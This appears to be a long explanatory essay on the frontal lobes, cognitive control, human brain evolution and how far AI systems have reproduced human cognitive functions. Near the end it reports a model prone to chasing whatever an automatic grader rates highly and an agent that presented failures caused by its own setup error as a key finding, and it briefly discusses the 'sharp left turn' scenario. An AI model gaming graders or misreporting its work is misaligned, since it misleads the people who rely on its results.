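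This suggests that grammar separates from reasoning more cleanly than word meaning does. Another possible explanation is that strokes that destroy word meaning are often large and may also damage neighbouring areas needed for reasoning. Exact arithmetic also appears to depend on language. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, damage that impaired exact number skills was associated with damage that impaired language, while rough estimation followed a different pattern.

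Woolgar and colleagues, who defend separation, limit their claim to adults and accept that children may need language to develop some other abilities. As with the two patients injured in infancy, a function may depend on something while it develops but not afterwards.

### Loops below the cortex

The cortex works with other parts of the brain. Each frontal area sends signals to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep inside the brain. The basal ganglia pass these signals to the thalamus, a relay station at the brain's centre, which returns them to the frontal area they came from. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the thalamus, and by lifting this inhibition selectively, they can let some signals through and block others.

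A system that holds a goal needs such a gate so that it can keep the goal despite distractions and still replace it when something important happens. Some patients with frontal lobe damage cannot drop an old rule, while others follow every distraction. Miller and Cohen favour the idea that dopamine, a chemical messenger released by cells in the midbrain, opens the gate. These cells fire in bursts when something unexpected signals a reward. For example, someone walking to work who notices a $20 bill has to drop the goal of getting to work just long enough to pick up the money.

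The same bursts strengthen whichever connections were active just before a reward, so the system could learn from experience when to open the gate. Without such learning, the theory would need a little person inside the head to decide when goals should change. Miller and Cohen left open the large problem of how the brain changes a sub-goal, such as the next move in a chess game, while keeping the strategy that the move serves. They thought the answer probably involved the basal ganglia.

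Diseases of the deeper structures confirm that frontal functions depend on them. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells in the midbrain, and patients have trouble with card sorting much as people with frontal lesions do. Strokes in the thalamus can cause aphasia even though they leave the cortex intact. *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role* compared thalamic strokes that harmed language with others that did not. Those that harmed language were in places with especially strong connections to Broca's area, and the pattern of connections predicted the severity of language problems in patients held out of the first analysis.

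Many researchers have therefore stopped looking for a single place in the brain for each function. In *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026) use layered network models to relate the deficits of people with slow-growing brain tumours to distributed damage and broken connections. *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* reports a statistical analysis of stroke patients' test scores that produced one factor for language and general performance, one for control, and two that mixed language with control.

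None of this rules out copying. In the theory of gating, dopamine matters because of when it arrives and what it changes, and a program can represent both with a number. Miller and Cohen point out that the properties of dopamine cells match signals already used in computer models of learning. But without something to do the work of the basal ganglia and dopamine, a copy of the frontal lobes would have no way to determine when to update the information it holds.

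### One learning algorithm for the whole cortex?

Some researchers think the similarity of tissue across the cortex matters more than which functions depend on which tissue. Nearly everywhere in the cortex, cells lie in about six layers and form narrow vertical columns with similar wiring. The American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued in 1978 that all areas of the cortex perform the same basic operation. In his view, an area handles vision or touch because of where its input comes from, not because it processes the input in a special way.

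Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain research, popularised the idea in his books *On Intelligence* (2004) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In the later book, he proposes that each of roughly 150,000 columns learns its own models of objects, and that the columns decide by a kind of vote what the person is perceiving. Jacob Cannell applied the idea to AI in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that evolution supplied a general learning system with some simple built-in circuits and rewards, and that this system learns nearly all of its specific functions during life.

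The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the signals to see. Similarly, in people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille by touch, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes them misread.

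Finding separate parts in adults does not refute the hypothesis. An area that learns only from speech will end up specialised for speech, whatever algorithm it runs, and damage to it will then harm speech and little else. The Stroop network is a small example. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* explains that its reading and colour-naming pathways differ only in how much training each received.

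But the cortex varies from area to area. The layer that receives most incoming signals is thick in visual cortex and hardly visible in the areas that control movement. In macaques, a typical cell in the foremost prefrontal areas has more than ten times as many contact points for incoming signals as one in the first visual area. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and the cells in their rewired cortex were arranged in a less orderly way. The neuroscientists Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses various elementary computations, and that researchers had found no single one that explained everything it does.

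The two patients injured in infancy are also evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which any piece of cortex can learn any function. If that were true, each baby's remaining cortex should have taken over the missing social learning, but it had not done so by adulthood in either patient. Two cases cannot settle this, since the damage may have cut connections that no other area could replace.

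At most, then, the cortex runs one algorithm with different settings in different places. It will be hard to tell whether these differences are only settings or amount to several algorithms until somebody can write the algorithm down. The hypothesis also covers only the cortex. The basal ganglia learn from reward, and the hippocampus, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, stores single episodes. A full copy would also need at least these two kinds of learning.

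### What follows for copying

If cognitive functions were largely independent modules, engineers could copy them in any order, and each copy would work as soon as it was finished. They could infer little from one success about how soon the next would follow. The claim that machines will one day have every important human function would also take a long time to come true, since the last module might be as hard to copy as the first. The evidence for independent modules is strongest for perception and much of language, where an adult can lose one ability and keep most of the others.

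Control is different because it steers other processes. A copied control system would do nothing until it had perception, memory and skills to steer. A machine with all of those but no control might, like E.V.R., give excellent answers but work chaotically. Adding control could improve its performance on many tasks at once, so progress might look slow for years and then very fast.

If one algorithm produces most of the cortex's functions, an engineer who found it, or an equally good one, would not have to copy most functions individually. The same program would learn to see from pictures and to converse from text. The hard part would be supplying the right experience and rewards, rather than designing functions. But the infant cases suggest that a learning system missing one component may never acquire a whole class of knowledge.

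The evidence best fits a combination of these possibilities, in which much of the cortex learns in a similar way, this learning produces specialised areas, and a control system depends on both and on structures beneath the cortex. Whatever the exact combination, a machine said to have acquired planning or self-control should be tested on the kinds of task that frontal patients fail. E.V.R. would have passed card sorting, an IQ test and an interview about ethics. Patients like him had trouble when they were given a list of errands in a real shopping area, or six small jobs with nobody telling them when to move on to the next.

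## Did a small change in the frontal lobes cause humanity's rapid rise?

Some people see human evolution as a precedent for the idea that adding control to a machine could improve many of its abilities at once. They argue that ape brains changed modestly, mainly in the frontal lobes, and that the apes' descendants soon built farms, cities and spacecraft. If they are right, one last small addition to a machine might have equally large effects.

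The precedent holds only if the frontal lobes changed more than the rest of the brain and the new abilities followed soon afterwards. Anatomists have argued about the size of the frontal lobes for more than a century. The evidence about timing, from fossils and stone tools, is clearer.

### Measuring the frontal lobes

In 1912 the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann reported that the frontal lobe takes up a smaller share of the brain in chimpanzees than in humans. CARTA's *Frontal Lobe Size*, a summary from a research centre on human origins, notes that some later studies confirmed this and others did not. Gerhardt von Bonin wrote in 1948 that "man has precisely the frontal lobe which he deserves", given the size of his brain.

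Most of these comparisons included no great apes except the chimpanzee. In *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex*, Semendeferi, Lu and colleagues (2002) included all the great apes, using brain scans of living animals. The team scanned 10 humans, 15 great apes, 4 lesser apes and 5 monkeys, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*. The human frontal cortex was as large as expected for a primate with a brain our size. CARTA puts the human frontal lobe at 35 to 38.5 per cent of the cerebral hemispheres, which overlaps with the great ape range, although ours is three to four times as large in absolute terms.

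But the lobe's total share could have stayed much the same even if the prefrontal cortex had grown faster than the frontal movement areas. So in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) measured the prefrontal cortex separately in scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They drew its boundary mainly by cell structure, because the fourth of the cortex's six layers is visible in most prefrontal areas but missing in the movement areas behind them. For comparison, they used a cruder boundary from earlier studies, which counts all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves.

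| Volume of grey matter (cm³) | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 512 | 134 | 34.4 |
| Prefrontal cortex, by cell structure | 105 (21%) | 23.2 (17%) | 4.4 (13%) |
| Prefrontal cortex, by the corpus callosum | 77.2 (15%) | 18.5 (14%) | 3.34 (10%) |
| First visual area | 14.0 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Main movement area | 11.2 | 8.1 | 1.4 |

The cruder boundary almost removes the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because it misses more of the prefrontal cortex in humans than in the other species. The difference is larger in white matter, the fibres that connect brain areas. Even with the cruder boundary, the prefrontal region contains 12 per cent of all white matter in humans, 7 per cent in chimpanzees and 5 per cent in macaques.

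### Larger than what?

Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, had already analysed five independent data sets and found that the human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were as large as expected from the size of the rest of the brain. They accepted that the frontal lobes' share of the brain had risen, but argued that this share is the wrong measure. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* quotes their warning that anyone who ignores scaling would have to conclude that llamas have more of the qualities of the frontal cortex than monkeys do.

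As a brain gets bigger, its parts grow at different rates. Biologists describe this with a power law, in which the size of a part is proportional to the size of the whole raised to some exponent. CARTA gives an exponent of 1.18 for the primate frontal cortex relative to the whole brain, so when the brain doubles in size, the frontal cortex becomes 2.27 times as large. Its share of the brain therefore increases in every primate lineage that evolves a larger brain, without special selection for frontal abilities.

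The volumes in the table show that whether humans have more prefrontal cortex than expected depends on the baseline. On logarithmic scales, a straight line through the macaque and the chimpanzee predicts about 120 cm³ of prefrontal cortex for a primate with as much cortex as we have. Humans have 105 cm³, or 12 per cent less. If the baseline is the first visual area, the same two species predict only 82 cm³, and humans have 28 per cent more than that. With the main movement area as the baseline, the prediction falls to about 32 cm³, and humans have more than three times as much. A line through two species can't test a theory, and macaques have an unusually small movement area, but the three calculations use the same human brain and differ only in the baseline.

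Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, defend the second kind of measure, comparing the prefrontal cortex with the sensory areas that supply its information. By this measure, human prefrontal expansion far exceeds the primate trend. They found an excess even relative to the rest of the cortex, though it was clear in Brodmann's old data (p = 0.007) and only borderline in a newer data set (p = 0.061), where p is the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference.

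In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, Barton and Montgomery replied to Donahue's team that a bigger brain may need proportionally more prefrontal tissue just to do the same job. A bigger brain's fibres are longer and must be thicker to carry signals as quickly, which would explain why the largest difference is in white matter. In *Reply to Barton and Montgomery*, Donahue and colleagues maintained their case for preferential expansion.

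Cell counts support Barton's side. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* reports that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons (nerve cells) are in the prefrontal region, in both humans and other primates. But the study used the corpus callosum boundary and, as Donahue and colleagues point out, examined only one brain per species. They add that prefrontal neurons have more elaborate branches than neurons in sensory areas, so counting cells underestimates what the region can do.

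The comparisons measure different things. Barton tests whether evolution enlarged the prefrontal cortex more than expected for a brain that size, and it probably didn't, or did so only slightly. Smaers compares the controlling areas with the areas that supply them, and that ratio has certainly risen. But it rose partly because the first visual area grew little, since monkeys already had sharp vision.

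Neither answer gives much support to the precedent. Smaers and colleagues date a major shift to the common ancestor of the great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago, but gorillas and orangutans inherited it without a rise like humanity's. They also find a later shift on the human branch alone. But *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* found that areas of the parietal and temporal lobes also take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques, so the frontal lobes grew along with much of the rest of the cortex.

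### How long the brain took to grow

*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) compiles the braincase volumes of 193 fossils from the past seven million years. The earliest group, which includes the upright-walking australopithecines, averaged 454 millilitres, not much more than a great ape today. Early and middle members of our genus, *Homo*, averaged 1,012 millilitres, and Neanderthals and modern humans averaged 1,443. A statistical analysis found that the pace of growth increased about 2.1 million years ago and changed again about 113,000 years ago.

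The human brain grew from about 500 to 1,443 millilitres in two million years. That is less than half a millilitre per thousand years, but it is fast for evolution. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* estimates that a typical primate of our body weight would have a braincase of 438 millilitres, whereas ours averages 1,478. The paper also found that growth accelerated along the human line. But the growth still took tens of thousands of generations. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, was not exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain.

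Fossils provide little evidence about the frontal lobes in particular. The brain's folds leave faint marks inside the skull, and according to *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System* (Bruner, 2017), the frontal folds have followed a similar pattern in all human species for at least two million years. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* describes frontal folds of an advanced type in *Homo naledi*, a relative from southern Africa whose brain was much smaller than ours. Weber notes that archaeologists have found no stone tools associated with the species. A modern-looking frontal surface evidently did not bring modern abilities, though folds don't show how a brain was wired.

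### Genes that enlarge the cortex

A small genetic change can have a large effect on growth. Before birth, stem cells in the brain first multiply and later turn into neurons. One extra round of doubling before they switch would produce twice as many stem cells, and two extra rounds would produce four times as many. The human cortex has 3.8 times the volume of the chimpanzee's.

Geneticists have found several genes, unique to humans, that act at this stage. One of them, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of an older gene, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. In 2015, Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden put it into mouse embryos. It increased the number of stem cells of a type that is common in humans and rare in mice, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex folded. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues put the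 gene into marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The team ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

NOTCH2NL came from a damaged copy of another gene. Chimpanzees and gorillas still carry that copy in a form that does not work, but a repair three to four million years ago made it active in our ancestors. Teams led by David Haussler in California and Pierre Vanderhaeghen in Brussels showed in 2018 that NOTCH2NL keeps stem cells multiplying for longer. When Haussler's team deleted it from human cells and grew them into small clumps of brain tissue, the cells turned into neurons too early. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains NOTCH2NL often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, although the stretch also contains other genes.

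The gene TKTL1 is the best candidate for a change specific to the frontal lobes. In nearly everyone alive, its protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Huttner and colleagues reported that the modern version increased the number of the same type of stem cell in mouse embryos, while the Neanderthal version did not. The gene is also most active at the front of the fetal cortex. Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri objected the next year that a few people today carry the Neanderthal version, so the gene does not fully distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals.

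These experiments show what a gene can do in a mouse, a monkey or a dish, but not how much of our ancestors' brain growth it caused. The dates also fit poorly with a sudden change, because ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL both arose at least a million years before brains began to grow quickly. TKTL1 cannot explain a difference in total brain size between us and Neanderthals, because their braincases averaged 1,426 millilitres, nearly the same as ours.

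### Changes in how information flows

Connections between brain regions may matter more than the size of the frontal lobes. Barton and Venditti recommended studying networks that span the brain, and Semendeferi's team suggested that richer connections could explain human abilities without any extra growth of the frontal lobes. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, develop this idea for the whole animal kingdom. They define a major transition as a change in the paths that information takes through a nervous system, which alters what the animal's descendants can evolve, and they propose five such transitions.

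| Pattern | Examples | How information moves | What could then evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | hydras, jellyfish | between nearby sensors and muscles | coordination of larger bodies, simple learning |
| Centralised | flatworms, roundworms | one way, through a brain that directs the body | combining several senses, complex limbs |
| Recurrent | insects | in loops that return results to earlier stages | working memory, links between events at different times |
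| Laminated | vertebrates, octopuses | through many interacting loops at once | prediction over several timescales, new uses for old circuits |
| Reflective | humans | along routes that the brain can represent and alter | efficient use of language, cumulative culture |

Natural selection doesn't favor a change for its future benefits, so a transition needs an immediate advantage. Barron and colleagues think the advantage was usually that animals could do the same things with fewer connections or circuits. Connecting 20 sense organs directly to one another takes 190 links, but connecting each to a central brain takes 20. A loop can run a signal through one small circuit ten times, while a one-way system would need ten circuits in a row. In both cases, the first animals with the new pattern may have had no new abilities. Those evolved later, in descendants that inherited the pattern.

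The fifth transition comes closest to the popular story about the frontal lobes. Programmers call a program reflective if it can read and change its own code. Barron and colleagues suggest that human brains, particularly the frontal lobes, can represent the order in which they process information and change it to suit the task. A person can then learn a better way to work on a problem as well as the answer to it. Language lets people pass these procedures to one another as instructions and divide up work that no individual could do alone.

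This is a plausible account of how a modest rearrangement could matter more than a large increase in size. Barron and colleagues present it as speculative, though, because brains do not fossilise, and they explain only how each transition could have happened. They also say that transitions need not be sudden. The first four made new developments possible, but these still evolved at natural selection's usual pace. Only the fifth gives a reason to expect faster change, because from then on people could develop new procedures by thinking and talking, without waiting for new genes.

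### Culture as a second inheritance

The rival explanation is that humanity's rapid rise came from cultural accumulation, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. Weber calls culture a second inheritance system. Genes pass only from parents to children, but a technique can spread between unrelated people within days.

The archaeological record fits this explanation better than it fits a change in the frontal lobes. Our ancestors began to make simple stone tools about 3.3 million years ago, long before brains expanded. One style, the Oldowan, stayed much the same for about 700,000 years. Weber reports a suggestion that its makers learned too imprecisely from one another for improvements to last. Symmetrical hand axes, which untrained people today find hard to make, appeared around 1.7 million years ago. Wooden spears and the regular use of fire date from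 about 300,000 years ago, and farming and writing began within about the last 12,000 years. At the average rate of growth since brains began to expand, the brain would gain less than six millilitres in 12,000 years.

Even the "human revolution" of art and finer tools, which archaeologists once dated to between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, may have been gradual. *Gorillas Agree* explains that the idea of a revolution came largely from European sites, and that many of the same kinds of objects appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier.

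A simple model shows how accumulating knowledge could produce a sudden rise with no change in the brain. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of useful knowledge and passes on a fixed fraction of everything it knows.

| Fraction handed on | Knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | grows without limit |

The long-run level of knowledge is 1 divided by the fraction lost each generation. In this model, raising the fraction passed on from 0.9 to 0.99 eventually makes people ten times as knowledgeable, although no individual has become better at discovering things. A population that starts from nothing and passes on 0.99 of its knowledge each generation would have about 63 units after a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. The model leaves out that people who know more also discover more, and that larger populations contain more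 discoverers.

The model is also compatible with a biological cause. Other apes have local traditions, according to Smaers and colleagues, but humans build on theirs far more than any other animal does. Something about human brains must therefore have raised the fraction of learning that is passed on, perhaps the capacity for language and teaching. Brains and culture may also have driven each other, and Miller and colleagues note that such feedback would produce the acceleration seen in brain growth. So a modest change in the brain may have set off humanity's rapid rise by letting people pass on more of what they learned. The human precedent supports the claim that rapid change can follow a new channel of inheritance, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a slightly better brain alone.

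### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, used this difference in his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains and outrun the methods that kept it safe. People who expect it often cite humans, whose abilities rose rapidly after millions of years of slow evolution.

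Pope answers that brains did vastly more learning than evolution did, because a brain adjusts its connections throughout life while natural selection can adjust the genes only once per generation. Nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Once people could teach one another well enough, the next generation could build on what they had learned over a lifetime. On this view, the jump was so sharp because so much learning had previously been lost, and it could happen only once.

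Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning in this way. Training changes the model's weights directly, and the changes stay there. AI has no comparable loss to reverse, so the human jump gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Pope does not rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data.

The argument works well against the claim that intelligence naturally arrives in a leap. It gives less reason to think that AI has no such store, because a model also learns while it is being used. An agent that spends hours on a task may discover how an unfamiliar program behaves and which approaches fail. Its weights usually don't change, so unless somebody saves what it found, the next agent starts from the same point, much like an animal without culture. If machines could keep this learning and share it among their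 copies, they would have their own equivalent of human culture.

Such a jump may be smaller than ours was. Our ancestors began with almost no accumulated culture, but a model trained on human writing starts with much of what people have saved over thousands of years. It would gain what machines now discover in use and then lose, and the size of that gain depends on how much of it their training had not already given them.

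## How many human cognitive functions have machines reproduced so far?

The three ways of copying cognitive functions into machines have progressed unequally. Emulation has produced models of simple behaviours in worms, flies and young fish, but of no human function. Programs organised like a brain are mostly research demonstrations. Training accounts for nearly everything else reproduced so far. By late 2026 the best trained models solve unfamiliar puzzles in fewer moves than a typical person, but they still produce office work that an employer would send back.

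### How far emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. An emulation must also produce them through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary may imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote about, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either contain the memory or lack it. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain.

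To emulate an animal's brain, researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive. After its death, they slice the brain into sections tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph these under an electron microscope. Software then traces the nerve fibres, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses, the contact points between them. Finally, programmers build a network with the same connections, adjust it to match part of the recordings and test it on the rest.

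| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half of the neurons | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | about 80% of the brain | eye control, swimming with a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands of neurons | circuits for feeding and grooming |
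| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about a million neurons | pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | tiny regions in patients | no behaviour, only trial runs of the hardware |

The fruit fly's brain is the largest that anyone has mapped completely. Models of the whole fly brain built from such a map have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits the fly uses for feeding and grooming. But Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of all five animals on ten dimensions, and none scored well on all ten. Most of the models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. In the theory of prefrontal control, such a signal lets a new goal replace an old one, so a model of the frontal lobes without neuromodulators would lack that signal. Nobody has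 yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so researchers cannot compare a whole-brain model with a complete record of activity.

Maps of mammal brains still cover only fragments. The map of mouse visual cortex published in 2025 covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

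Cost is part of the reason. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for human corrections, or roughly $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. The projection has some support, because new tracing software makes far fewer mistakes and so leaves people much less to correct.

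Computing power matters less. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of the mouse brain needs about 100 trillion calculations a second, which a single modern chip can deliver, although the model would not fit in that chip's memory. Moravec estimated that the same speed would be enough to match what a whole human brain does, without modelling its neurons one by one. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so modelling them all seems to need over a thousand times the computing power Moravec estimated. Both estimates are rough, but a gap that large gives companies a good reason to train models instead of copying the brain's mechanism.

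*At a glance* estimates that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that simulating a human brain will take a few decades. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Forecasts based on that workforce could prove too cautious if AI takes over more of the work, as it already has in tracing.

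To pass a test of heredity, emulation would also have to produce a model of one fly's brain that behaves more like that fly than like other flies. Builders of emulations rarely discuss this test. Researchers would have to record and then scan several individuals of the same species to carry it out, and *At a glance* lists such a comparison, of five to twenty insects, among the projects that still need a funder.

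### Programs with the layout of a brain

Howard Schneider's Causal Cognitive Architecture imitates the cortex much more loosely. Schneider (2024), in *The emergence of enhanced intelligence in a brain-inspired cognitive architecture*, starts from the hypothesis that navigation circuits in the ancestors of mammals duplicated many times and became the cortex. The program therefore represents each of the cortex's small columns as a "navigation map", a grid whose cells hold sensed features and links to other maps. It runs in cycles:

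1. The program matches the input from each sense to the most similar stored map for that sense, then corrects the map where the input differs.
2. It matches the results to a map in memory that combines several senses. The corrected version becomes the working map.
3. A small procedure, either built in or learned, operates on the working map, for instance by comparing two grids. The choice of procedure depends on the input, the current goals and the previous cycle.
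4. The result drives an action, and the next cycle begins.

Schneider reports that strengthening some of the feedback between these stages produced reasoning about causes, reasoning by analogy and most of what it takes to combine words into new sentences. A few more changes then produced planning beyond the human level. If these results hold up, they support the idea that a modest rearrangement of a brain can open up new abilities. However, the evidence comes from simulated scenes, and Schneider's example map is only six cells by six. Designs of this type have often worked in small worlds but have been hard to extend to large ones.

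In 2025, Taylor Webb and colleagues described a planner that combines a brain-like layout with training. It uses several copies of a language model, each doing a job that neuroscientists associate with the prefrontal cortex. One breaks the task into sub-goals, another proposes actions, and others check those actions for errors, predict their results and judge how close each result is to the goal. The planner did better than the language model on its own at finding routes through networks and at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that psychologists also give to patients with frontal lobe damage. Both used the same model, so the gain came from the arrangement. The modules divide up tasks as the prefrontal cortex does, but they do not work like brain tissue.

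In *Computational Implementation of Frontal Lobe Functions*, a talk to Japanese neurologists, Arakawa (2025) argued that training alone cannot give a machine fluid intelligence. Arakawa described fluid intelligence as essentially search, in which people try something, remember what failed and try something else, whereas a trained network has only learned skills. A machine would also need to find relations, form hypotheses about them and keep track of those it has rejected. Arakawa grouped card sorting, Raven's matrices and the ARC puzzles, a series of tests for AI, because all of them require the solver to discover a rule.

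### Puzzles without instructions

The third ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, allows a fairly direct check of that argument. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent.

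| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November scores for Astra appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the one for Fable appears in his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The two columns differ in what the model can keep between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long.

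OpenAI, which makes the Sol and Astra models, began using the second arrangement in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol got a poor result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out setups built for the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use. The arrangement seems fair, because people who play the games also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

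Engineers gave Sol a working memory from outside, and its score rose almost fivefold without any change to the model, so working memory was much of what it had lacked. Arakawa was partly right, because a network that has to restart its reasoning at every move does search badly. But the missing architecture was small, and nobody had to model it on the frontal lobes. By September, a network with a better external memory was solving nearly all the games, although they were new to it.

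GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan ahead. In the standard setup, it scored 38.6 per cent at a medium level of reasoning, and the full test cost $48,090. At the highest level, it reasoned more before each move but made fewer moves, scoring 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,098.

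### The other functions

An earlier assessment of AI was much less favourable. RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents*, an extract from a 2025 book by Liu and colleagues, sorts mental functions by brain region and grades AI's progress on each as well developed, partial or underexplored. Among the functions of the cortex, only language, hearing and visual recognition were graded well developed. Planning, decision-making, attention and working memory were partial. Switching strategies, suppressing impulses, remembering past experiences and lifelong learning were underexplored.

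The low grade for switching was already hard to reconcile with results from the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which neurologists use. In 2025 Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave the test to three leading models. When the cards were described in text and the models could reason step by step, they matched or beat healthy people, though their scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task. The grade for planning is now out of date. Liu and colleagues' doubts about suppressing impulses have held up better. Their example was a system that exploits a loophole in its reward, and Mowshowitz still describes GPT-6.2 Astra as prone to pursuing whatever an automatic grader will rate highly.

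Machines have also advanced at movement, which Moravec thought harder to copy than reasoning. Robots controlled by Fable 5.2, a general model, have solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and the model can do some jobs it wasn't trained for. Astra's success rate on Ember-0, a test of robot control, is 41 per cent, about twice the previous best. Robots have begun to acquire general skill with their hands, but they still fail more often than not.

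Machines have progressed less in learning from experience. Even in ARC-AGI-3, a model keeps what it learns only as long as someone saves its notes and reasoning, whereas people form new memories and build on them for decades without such help.

### Passing the test and failing the job

The accountant E.V.R. kept a high IQ but could no longer run his life, which is a reason not to rely on puzzles as tests, even puzzles without instructions. A game has a definite end, and the program scores every attempt in the same way. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, which is closer to the shopping errands that patients with frontal lobe damage failed.

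In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that human graders checked AI models' work on each task against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. All of this work would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable, given many examples of Epoch's style, drew a chart so full of information that it was hard to read.

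A follow-up in November tested six models, including newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

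Some of the gap is arithmetic. Imagine a task with ten requirements, each of which a model meets independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
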